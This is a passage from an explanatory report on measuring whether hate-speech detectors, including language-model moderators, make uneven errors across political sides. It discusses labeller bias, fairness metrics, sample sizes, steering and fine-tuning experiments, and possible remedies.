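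Forcing the flag rates to be equal would make an unbiased detector biased. To reach only 125 flags for group B, the detector might catch 100 of group B's hateful posts and wrongly flag 25 harmless ones. Its recall would then be 50% for group B, compared with 80% for group A. Matched sentences avoid this problem because both groups receive the same insults.

Misinformation on Twitter is a real example of two groups that behaved differently and were sanctioned at different rates. In *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh (2024) describes a study that he and colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Trump and half supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, but the Trump group had shared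 about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

That finding would mean little if the people who rated the sites were biased. The researchers therefore used two sets of ratings for the 60 sites, one from eight professional fact-checkers and one from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Both gave the same result. The researchers conclude that even a neutral rule against misinformation would have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters. They do not rule out that Twitter was also biased.

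Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar pattern in Community Notes, a programme on X that lets users write notes on posts they consider misleading. X displays a note only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Republicans had written about 60% of the posts that attracted notes, but 70% of the posts whose notes were displayed. The gap widened when agreement was required, whereas it should have narrowed if it had come only from left-wing users targeting their opponents.

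The analogy with hate speech has limits. These studies show that unequal sanctions can follow from unequal behaviour, but they do not show which side posts more hate. People from both parties also largely accepted the studies' measure of quality, and such agreement is harder to find for hate speech.

### Harder posts on one side

Researchers can try to compare posts that are equally bad. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (Macpherson, 2025), a review by the policy director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, describes a 2020 study of YouTube comments. Moderators removed more comments under right-leaning videos, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for extreme content, misinformation and how viewers had responded. This is good evidence against a simple bias, unless the measures of extremity and misinformation are themselves slanted,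 in which case adjusting for them can hide a real bias.

Comparing error rates removes the effect of how much hate each side posts, but one side's harmless posts may still be harder to judge. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) shows this for identity groups. GLM, a Chinese model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people in a test set, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups. When the researchers compared groups on matched items, the gap in GLM's error rate between Black people and other groups fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

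Differences in missed hate mostly remained after the matching, so the composition of the test set explains differences in false alarms better than differences in missed hate.

The same study found that another model, MiniMax, misjudged 27 of 173 statements that quote hate speech in order to challenge it. These errors were spread evenly over the target groups, but they could still affect some users more than others. If left-wing users more often quote racist remarks to condemn them, a detector with this weakness will wrongly flag more left-wing posts. A different weakness, such as mistaking swearing for hate, could affect right-wing posts more. Either gap would be a real burden on the users affected, but it would not have to come from the model's political leaning.

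### Labellers' politics

All these error rates depend on human labels, and people's politics affects how they label. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swear words but no slurs. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

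Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of -0.44 with conservatism) and less offensive (-0.37). A scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment toward minorities, predicted the racism ratings better than conservatism did (-0.57). Conservatives rated posts with swear words as somewhat more offensive (0.17).

A second study, with 571 posts and 173 participants, had six people rate each post, which is closer to how developers collect training data. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Racist beliefs again predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but this time conservatism did not significantly predict them. Beliefs about race therefore seem to matter more for these posts than conservatism does.

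According to Sap and colleagues, the difference between conservative and liberal labellers reverses depending on the type of post. A detector trained on conservative labels might therefore miss more attacks on Black people and also wrongly flag more harmless posts written by Black people. In that case, lowering the detector's threshold would not have the same effect as replacing the conservative labellers with liberals, because it would flag even more harmless posts.

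Existing datasets may already contain such a slant. Sap and colleagues note that the creators of some hate speech datasets chose labellers for their liberal ideology. They also found that, for anti-Black posts, scores from the Perspective API correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers describe this comparison as a pilot study.

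Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) found the opposite political pattern in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, where they asked 34 Americans to label 1,000 X posts about the 2024 election. Labellers who were further right chose "hate speech" more often, although the correlation was weak (about 0.14). Only six of the 34 called themselves conservative or very conservative, and only three were Republicans, so a few unusually strict people could have produced the result, even though the analysis covers about 3,000 judgements.

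The definition may also explain the difference, because it included false statements that damage a person's reputation. Such accusations are common in elections, but most hate speech policies do not cover them. Labellers who judge attacks on politicians are answering a different question from labellers who judge posts about Black people. Neither study supports a general claim that one side is stricter about hate.

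### One set of answers, three accuracies

The 3,750 YouTube comments that Pofcher and colleagues had people from three political groups label show what this means for a model's score. Democrats and independents agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.48) more than either group did with Republicans (0.41 and 0.40). The researchers then compared the answers of three models, without any fine-tuning, with each group's labels:

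| Labels matched (%) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6 | 58.6 | 55.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5 | 52.6 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4 | 50.9 | 48.1 |

Each row describes a single set of answers, so only the human labels used to score them change. All three models matched Republicans' labels least, scoring three to four points lower than they did against Democrats' labels. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models' biases are closer to those of Democrats and independents. Alternatively, the Republicans in the sample may have labelled less consistently, which would lower any model's match with them. Comparing several Republicans' labels for the same comments would distinguish between these explanations, but only one Republican labelled each comment.

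No model matched any group's labels especially well. Each model got at least 40% of the labels wrong by every group's standard, and the political gap is small by comparison.

### How a slanted label can create or hide a bias

Labels that favour one side can make a fair detector look biased. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts on each side are hateful under a written rule, and for each side the detector catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 harmless ones. Suppose also that the labellers are lenient toward the right and mark 50 of its hateful posts as harmless. The detector flagged 40 of those 50, and those 40 now count as false alarms.

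Slanted labels can also make a biased detector look fair. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 80 harmless right-wing posts instead of 40, but the labellers share its strictness and mark half of those 80 as hateful. The measured false positive rates change as follows:

| | Left-wing posts | Right-wing posts, correct labels | Right-wing posts, slanted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair detector, lenient labellers | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.4% |
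| Biased detector, equally strict labellers | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.3% |

In the first row, the detector seems almost twice as likely to flag harmless right-wing posts. In the second, it really is twice as likely, but the test barely shows it. Recall does not reveal the problem in either row, staying at 80% in the first and rising from 80% to 83% in the second.

A larger sample would not help, because it would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. High accuracy would not show that the labels are fair either, since the slanted labels in the second row raise the detector's accuracy on right-wing posts from 88% to 92%.

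The second case is most likely when the detector and the labels have a common source. If a company trains a classifier on its moderators' decisions and tests it on other decisions by the same moderators, the test will not reveal a slant that all the moderators share. The same is true if researchers use one language model to label posts and another to classify them, and both models learned similar associations.

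Wang and colleagues had six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta label the election posts. On hate speech, pairs of models had an average kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.32 for pairs of people. The researchers regard this consistency as a reason to use models as labellers, but models that share a slant will also agree with each other. The six models agreed much less with the human majority, with kappas from 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.46 for GPT-4o. A majority vote of three models reduces their individual errors but not a bias they share.

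*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) makes a related objection, that a model with a fixed ideological bias will under-represent some viewpoints when it replaces human labellers. The paper proposes adjusting the scores the model gives its possible answers to fit a particular labeller's perspective. One model could then stand in for several groups, but this would not show which group had applied a platform's rule correctly.

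### Majority labels or results for each group

Most datasets turn several opinions into one gold label by majority vote. This is practical because a platform needs one answer to decide whether to remove a post, and a vote filters out careless individual mistakes.

A majority vote does not filter out a view that most of the panel shares, and it can exaggerate political differences. Suppose liberals would call a certain kind of post hateful 80% of the time and conservatives 40% of the time. If they decide independently, a panel of three liberals will label it hateful about 90% of the time and a panel of three conservatives about 35% of the time, so the gap grows from 40 percentage points to about 54.

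Politically balanced panels only partly solve this. In Pofcher and colleagues' panels of one Democrat, one Republican and one independent, the Republican was the most likely to be outvoted, because the other two agreed with each other more often. All three gave different labels to 11.3% of the comments. The researchers left these comments out when they trained a model on the majority view, although a political slant would matter most for disputed comments.

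Reporting results separately for each group of labellers makes political bias easier to detect. If a detector wrongly flags right-wing posts more often than left-wing ones according to both Democrats and Republicans, the labellers' party politics probably doesn't explain the gap. If the gap appears only with Republican labels, the two groups partly disagree about what counts as hateful, and no change to the detector will satisfy both. Results scored against a single majority label don't show which of these situations applies.

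Separate results for each group are more expensive, since each group needs enough people to represent it. Wang and colleagues' study had only three Republicans, which was too few. Separate results also don't settle whose standard a platform should use. People with strong racist beliefs were the least likely to call anti-Black posts racist, and a platform that bans racist attacks has good reason not to treat their labels as equally valid.

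A detailed definition should reduce the disagreement. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked annotators for personal impressions instead of giving them a definition, which probably made the political differences larger than they would be among trained moderators. But they point out that earlier datasets with detailed definitions were still biased against African American English.

A label could instead require agreement across political lines, as Community Notes does. This would make it hard for either party to dismiss the labels as the other side's opinion. But posts without such agreement would either have no label or count as harmless by default. If they had no label, the test would miss any bias in how the detector handles disputed posts. If they counted as harmless, every flag on a disputed post would be scored as a mistake, and the side that wrote more of those posts would appear to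 suffer more false alarms.

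## How to test whether a leaning causes uneven errors

A detector's error rates can differ between left-wing and right-wing posts because of the posts, the labels or the model. A good test therefore fixes the posts and labels before anyone looks at the model's decisions. It first checks whether the error rates differ, then whether the model's leaning causes the difference.

### Setting up the comparison

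Researchers have to choose whether to compare errors by the author's politics or by the politics of the group a post is about, because the two tests need different posts. To test by author, they collect posts by people, such as elected politicians, whose politics they know from another source, and show the detector only the text. To test by target, they collect posts about left-wing and right-wing groups, whoever wrote them.

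A language model can detect an author's politics from the text even when the author's name is hidden. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B. When prompted directly, the model named the author's party correctly 64% of the time. Tam then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The classifier scored a random Republican tweet as more likely to be Republican than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. A hate speech detector built on such a model could therefore treat authors from the two parties differently without having their names.

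The labellers and the model should use the same written definition of hate speech. To study attacks on political groups, researchers need a definition that covers those groups, which most platform rules do not.

The sample must contain both hateful and harmless posts from each political side, unlike the 688 political posts in Civelli and colleagues' persona experiment. Hate is rare, but using an existing detector to find it would leave out the hate that the detector misses. A politically mixed panel should label the posts without seeing who wrote them, and researchers should report results for each group of labellers as well as for the majority.

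Researchers also need to vary the wording of the prompt. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models, and in all but the smallest, the average probability of the answer "hate" varied across wordings with a standard deviation of 6 to 10 percentage points. A wording that makes the model stricter with everyone by the same amount may hardly change the gap between the sides. To check whether the gap changes, researchers can run every wording on every post and calculate the gap for each wording. The confidence interval should reflect the number of posts (or of authors, if some wrote several), not the number of runs.

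### Equal error rates and what they miss

The usual standard for even errors is equalized odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined for yes-or-no predictions. A detector meets it if both groups have the same recall and the same false positive rate. A perfect detector always meets this standard, but it would fail a test for equal flag rates if a larger share of one group's posts were hateful.

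Hardt, Price and Srebro also define a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which covers only the people who deserve the favourable outcome. In moderation, those are the people who write harmless posts, so equal opportunity would require equal false positive rates but not equal rates of missed hate speech.

A detector can satisfy equalized odds without being able to recognize hate speech. One that flags nothing satisfies it, and so does one that flags posts by coin toss. A detector can also satisfy it at one threshold and fail it at another.

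Unequal error rates alone don't show what caused them. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical scoring systems. One adds points for belonging to a group. The other uses only a feature that predicts the outcome but is more common in one group. They chose the numbers so that groups, outcomes and scores have the same joint distribution in both cases, which means no test based on those three things can tell the systems apart. In moderation, the first system might add points for sounding right-wing, while the second might add points for hostile wording that one side uses more.

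Group-wise AUC avoids the dependence on a single threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, calculate three versions for each group:

- The first compares hateful and harmless posts within the group. A low value means the detector is bad at telling them apart.
- The second compares the group's harmless posts with everyone else's hateful ones. A low value points to false alarms in the group.
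- The third compares the group's hateful posts with everyone else's harmless ones. A low value points to missed hate in the group.

All three AUCs can be perfect while a detector is still unfair at the threshold it uses. Suppose harmless posts score 0.1 to 0.3 if they come from the left and 0.3 to 0.5 if they come from the right, and all hateful posts score above 0.6. Every hateful post scores higher than every harmless one, so each AUC is 1. But at a threshold of 0.4, the detector flags about half of the harmless right-wing posts and none of the harmless left-wing ones, whereas at 0.55 it would make no mistakes.

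Borkan and colleagues add a measure that detects this, the average equality gap. It compares the scores of harmless posts from one group with those of harmless posts from the rest, and does the same for hateful posts. The gap is zero if a post from the group is as likely to score higher than a post from the rest as it is to score lower. The measure can miss a group whose scores have the same average but a wider spread, so researchers should also publish the error rates at the threshold the platform uses.

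### A different threshold or poorer discrimination

If both error rates differ, the detector may be stricter with one side, worse at reading its posts, or both. Two numbers from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people spot faint signals, separate these possibilities:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is recall and F is the false positive rate. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d' means the detector separates hateful posts from harmless ones better. A higher c means it needs stronger evidence before it flags a post.

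The rates below come from the invented classifier in the opening section that was 88% accurate for both sides:

| | Right-wing authors | Left-wing authors |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (H) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | -1.28 | -1.64 |
| d' | 2.12 | 1.90 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The classifier discriminates almost equally well on both sides, but it needs much stronger evidence to flag a left-wing post. If c were 0.22 for left-wing posts too and d' stayed at 1.90, it would catch 77% of the hateful ones and wrongly flag 12% of the harmless ones, close to the 80% and 10% for right-wing posts. The threshold therefore accounts for about 17 of the 20 percentage points between the two recall rates, and poorer discrimination for only about three.

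A single threshold can produce both values of c, because c measures the threshold relative to each side's own scores.

In the persona experiment by Civelli and colleagues, Llama 70B had a d' of about 1.49 and a c of 0.11 with authoritarian-right personas, compared with 1.69 and -0.13 with libertarian-left ones. The libertarian-left personas therefore made the model stricter. They also made it somewhat better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, which the flagging rates did not show.

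The formulas assume that the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not. For Gemma 3 27B, Debevc and colleagues' figures give a d' of about 1.3 for posts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.9 for posts about Christians, although the AUCs are almost identical. The values of c differ much more, at -1.1 and 0.2 respectively. The evidence that the model flags posts about LGBTQ+ people far more readily is therefore stronger than any evidence that it is better at separating the hateful ones from the harmless ones.

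### How many posts a test needs

Small gaps require large samples. Suppose the true false positive rates are 5% for one side and 8% for the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need this many harmless posts per side:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 - 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the test found error rates of exactly 5% and 8%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points. That would establish a gap but leave its size very uncertain. Distinguishing error rates of 5% and 6% would take about 8,150 harmless posts per side.

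Researchers need to calculate the sample size for missed hate separately. They need about 290 hateful posts per side to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 70%. If 2% of posts are hateful, they would have to label roughly 14,500 randomly chosen posts from each side to find that many.

Using the same posts for both sides is much more efficient. In an experiment in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, three older models rated the toxicity of 5,000 harmless news comments several times, each time after a different one-line introduction. The results show how much each introduction raised the false positive rate compared with a neutral one:

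| Increase in percentage points | Introduction mentions Democrats | Introduction mentions Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The standard errors were at most 0.3 points because each comment served as its own comparison. The Republican introduction caused more false alarms in all three models, though the effect was tiny in GPT-4 Turbo. This is good evidence that a political cue can change a moderation decision, but it does not show that the models' own leaning was responsible. The difference in false alarms between real posts by left-wing and right-wing users could also be larger or smaller.

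### Why a correlation across models is not enough

The obvious way to test the causal claim is to measure the leaning and the error gap of many models and see whether the two rise together. Debevc and colleagues' Gemma 3 results show how misleading this could be:

| Model | Recall, hate against LGBTQ+ people | Recall, hate against Christians | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 67% | 72% | -5 |
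| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 69% | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89% | 44% | 45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96% | 60% | 36 |

Model size could explain both the Gemma models' political leaning and this difference. The larger models lean further left on the Political Compass Test and also show a larger difference, so a chart of one against the other would show a clear upward trend even if leaning had no effect on the errors. The 1B model answers the questionnaire almost at random and classifies posts little better than chance, so it can hardly show a consistent pattern in either.

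Safety training is another possible common cause. It could teach a model to be careful about attacks on minorities, which would affect its moderation decisions, and also move its questionnaire answers to the left. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with the version trained to follow instructions, in order to isolate this kind of training. The original training data could also shape both a model's politics and its knowledge of slurs.

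In principle, researchers could adjust for all three, but they would need many models that differ in leaning and not much else. With only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Models from one family also share data and training methods, so eight models from two families provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones.

### Changing the leaning of one model

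Shifting the leaning within a single model keeps its size and original training the same. Tam's method, steering, shifts the leaning without retraining. Her classifier identified a direction in Llama's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. She could push the model toward either side, and control how strongly, by adding more or less of that direction while it wrote.

When Tam pushed the model left, it continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer coverage, and a push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers" instead. But on repealing Obamacare, a push to the right still produced an argument against repeal. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's leaning at each strength of the push. Gurgurov and colleagues did so with a similar technique, which moved Llama 3.1 8B's English test scores in the intended direction under all 11 wordings.

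The next step would be to have the steered model classify the same labelled posts at several strengths. If the leaning causes the gap, the gap should change gradually as the leaning changes. The invented false positive rates below, for left-wing and right-wing authors, show two possible outcomes:

| Leaning after steering | If leaning causes the gap | If steering only changes strictness |
|---|---|---|
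| Further left | 4% and 10% | 7% and 10% |
| Unchanged | 5% and 8% | 5% and 8% |
| Near the centre | 6% and 6% | 3% and 6% |

In the first outcome, the gap shrinks from six points to zero as the model approaches the centre. In the second, the model becomes more lenient with everyone and the gap stays at three points. The rate for right-wing authors falls in both cases, so a researcher who measured only that rate could mistake the second outcome for the first.

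The experiment also needs controls. Pushing the model equally hard in an unrelated direction would show whether any disturbance of that size changes the gap. Researchers should also check d', because a push that damages the model's general ability could produce uneven errors for reasons unrelated to politics.

A second method is fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues trained left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced economics versions of GPT-4.1. The balanced version ended up to the right of the original model, so it is a better baseline than the original for judging the other two. All three versions scored within one percentage point of the original on a mathematics test. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained models on 5,000 left-leaning or 5,000 right-leaning statements from party manifestos, and warns that a model can become less left-leaning without becoming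 right-leaning.

Neither Tam nor Graham and colleagues had their altered models classify posts, so their results do not show whether the error gap would change with the leaning. Even if the gap changed gradually as the leaning did, some doubt would remain, because a direction learned from politicians' tweets also contains their topics and style. The claim that the leaning causes the gap would be much stronger if steering and fine-tuning, which change the model in different ways, changed the gap by similar amounts.

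### What to do about a gap

A platform can reduce a gap without knowing its cause. If most of the gap comes from the threshold, as in the worked example, the simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each side. Raising the threshold for right-wing posts until both false positive rates are 5% would halve the false positives on those posts. But recall on them would fall from 80% to 68%, so the detector would miss about 63 of 200 hateful posts instead of 40. Lowering the threshold for left-wing posts instead, until both rates are 10%, would raise recall on those posts from 60% to 73% but would double their false positives.

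Neither change would achieve equalized odds, because the detector is still better at telling hateful from non-hateful posts when the posts are right-wing. Hardt and colleagues show that equalized odds would then require making some decisions about right-wing posts at random, until the detector is no more accurate on them than on the other group's posts. The platform would also have to infer each author's politics and treat identical posts differently, which would be hard to defend in public. Separate thresholds are more practical for target groups, since the post itself usually names the group.

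Changing a single threshold shared by both sides avoids this problem but can still affect them unequally. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) finds this effect in a mathematical model rather than in data from a real platform. In the model, stricter moderation of toxic content makes members of an ideological minority post less, so readers on that side find less content they agree with and the welfare gap between the two groups grows.

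A more explicit policy in the prompt could help if the gap comes from ambiguity, for example about whether "conservatives" are a protected group, but there is little evidence that it would narrow a political gap. Debevc and colleagues' 2026 results show that the wording of an instruction can make a model stricter or more lenient overall, but this can happen without making the model more even. Telling a model to be neutral may also do little, because in the same study a centrist persona left models' questionnaire answers close to the default. Another drawback of a detailed policy is that someone has to make a political decision about which criticism of immigration or transgender rights it allows.

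Human review can correct false alarms, but reviewers who see only flagged posts won't find the hate speech that the detector missed. To reduce both kinds of error, they would also have to check a sample of the posts that passed, or those that scored just below the threshold. This is expensive, and Meta is instead replacing human reviews with AI. Reviewers can also add their own slant, since ideology predicted people's moderation preferences in Theocharis and colleagues' 2026 study.

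Developers could instead try to remove the leaning, but this helps only if the leaning causes the gap, and current methods are imprecise. When Tam removed the partisan direction from Llama's activations, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) adjusts the strength of steering based on the model's uncertainty to avoid overcorrecting. Graham and colleagues tried to limit unwanted shifts by mixing an equal amount of ordinary assistant data into the fine-tuning data. The right-leaning model then remained clearly shifted on only two of ten subjects, but the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and remained to the left on all ten.
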